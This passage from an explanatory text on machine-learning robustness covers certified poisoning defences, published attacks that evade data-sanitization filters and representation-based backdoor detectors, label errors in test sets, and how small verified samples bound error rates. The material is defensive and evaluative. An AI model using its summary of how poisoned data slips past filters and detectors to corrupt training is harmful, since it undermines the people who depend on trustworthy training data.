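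| Dataset | Poison added | Error under the attacks tried | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten ones and sevens | 30% | At most 4% | 7% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 30% | At most 4% | 10% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 3% | 23%, up from 12% | – |

The certificates assume that the clean training data represent future inputs and that the filter does not remove important clean records. The filter in the table also uses the true centre of each class, which a real defender has to estimate from poisoned data. With estimated centres and 30 percent poison, the error on the handwritten digits rose to 40 percent. The 7 percent certificate was valid, but only for the filter that uses the true centres, and no real defender can build that filter. Calculating this certificate also requires clean data, whereas the certificates from partition aggregation need only the data that the defender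 receives.

A defence can look strong because it was tested against weak attacks. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five common filters for linear classifiers against attackers who knew which filter they faced. With 3 percent poisoned data, the error of a spam detector rose from 3 to 24 percent, and the error on IMDB reviews from 12 to 29 percent. Earlier attacks failed against the same filters, so a developer who had tried only those would have judged the filters safe. The filters look for records that are individually unusual, which does not help much when an attacker coordinates the poisoned records.

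Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for neural networks in 2023. They tested defences that look for poisoned examples in a network's internal representations, as spectral signatures do, and attacks designed to evade these defences succeeded. In the same year, Fnu Suya and colleagues pointed out that linear classifiers on some datasets withstand the strongest known attacks without any defence. Evaluators should therefore also attack the undefended model, or they may credit a defence with robustness that comes from the dataset.

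### Wrong labels in the test set

Test sets contain wrong labels too. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller examined ten widely used test sets, using a program to flag suspicious labels and paid workers to check the flagged ones. They estimated that on average at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong, and at least 6 percent in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

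These errors can change which model looks better. To see when, take two models, A and B, that choose between two classes. Only the inputs on which they differ matter. Let A be right on a share a of the inputs where B is wrong, and B right on a share b where A is wrong, and let ηₐ and η_b be the shares of wrong labels in these two groups. Then

B's measured error − A's measured error = a(1 − 2ηₐ) − b(1 − 2η_b).

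Suppose an evaluator compares models A and B on a validation set in which some labels are wrong. If the error rate of the labels is below one half and is the same where only A is right as where only B is right, the noise shrinks the measured difference between the models but keeps their order, so a large enough set still ranks them correctly. If the two rates differ, the order can reverse. For example, suppose only A is right on 3 percent of inputs, mostly difficult ones, and 30 percent of the labels there are wrong. Only B is right on another 2 percent, where 5 percent of the labels are wrong. A is truly better by 1 percentage point, but B appears better by 0.6 points. The evaluator could fix this by having experts relabel only the 5 percent of inputs on which the models differ.

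Northcutt and colleagues found such a pattern in practice. On images whose original labels were wrong, smaller networks often matched the corrected labels better than larger ones, probably because larger networks also learn the annotators' habitual mistakes. With corrected labels, the larger ResNet-50 still beats the smaller ResNet-18 on ImageNet as a whole, but ResNet-18 would do better if the share of originally mislabeled images rose by about six percentage points.

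Experiments with artificial noise can reveal a mistake in a method's proof or code, but they do not test whether its assumptions about noise hold for real annotators. Many methods assume that labels flip at random, and an experimenter who flips labels at random makes that assumption true. The annotators of CIFAR-10 did not make errors at random, and several methods did worse on their labels than on artificially flipped ones.

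### What a small trusted sample can establish

The noise rate η cannot be estimated from the data unless the noise is random and the model class contains the true rule. When the model and a label disagree, either may be wrong.

A few records verified by experts can settle questions that no amount of unverified data could. In the earlier factory example, 70 percent of hot machines were labeled "faulty", and two explanations fitted the records. Either all the hot machines were faulty and the technician missed 30 percent of them, or 70 percent were faulty and he made no mistakes. An expert can determine which explanation is right by inspecting one hot machine labeled "sound", since it would be faulty under the first explanation but not the second.

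Experts can check a claimed limit on η, the share of records that are wrong, by verifying m records chosen at random. The chance that they find no errors is (1 − η)^m. For η = 1 percent and m = 299, this is just under 5 percent. So if they find no errors in 299 records, the user can be 95 percent confident that at most 1 percent of the dataset is wrong, whether it has ten thousand records or ten billion.

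A model's error can also be measured directly on verified examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2M/δ)/(2t²) examples are enough to measure the error of each of M models to within t, with a failure probability of at most δ. The table uses δ = 0.05, or 95 percent confidence.

| Goal | Verified examples |
|---|---|
| Show that at most 1% of the records are wrong, if experts find no errors | 299 |
| Show the same for each of 20 groups of records | 597 per group, 11,940 in total |
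| Measure one model's error to within 2 percentage points | 4,612 |
| Measure the errors of 100 models to within 2 points each | 10,368 |

The last two figures hold no matter how corrupt the training data are. They require a random sample of the inputs that the model will receive in use. The sample must have played no part in training, and an attacker must not be able to alter it. The experts must also be right, because if they share the annotators' misconceptions, they will confirm the same mistakes.

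A random sample is also a poor way to detect very rare corruption. If an attacker has planted 250 documents among a billion, experts would have to read about 12 million random documents to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of them, and they would still have to recognize it.
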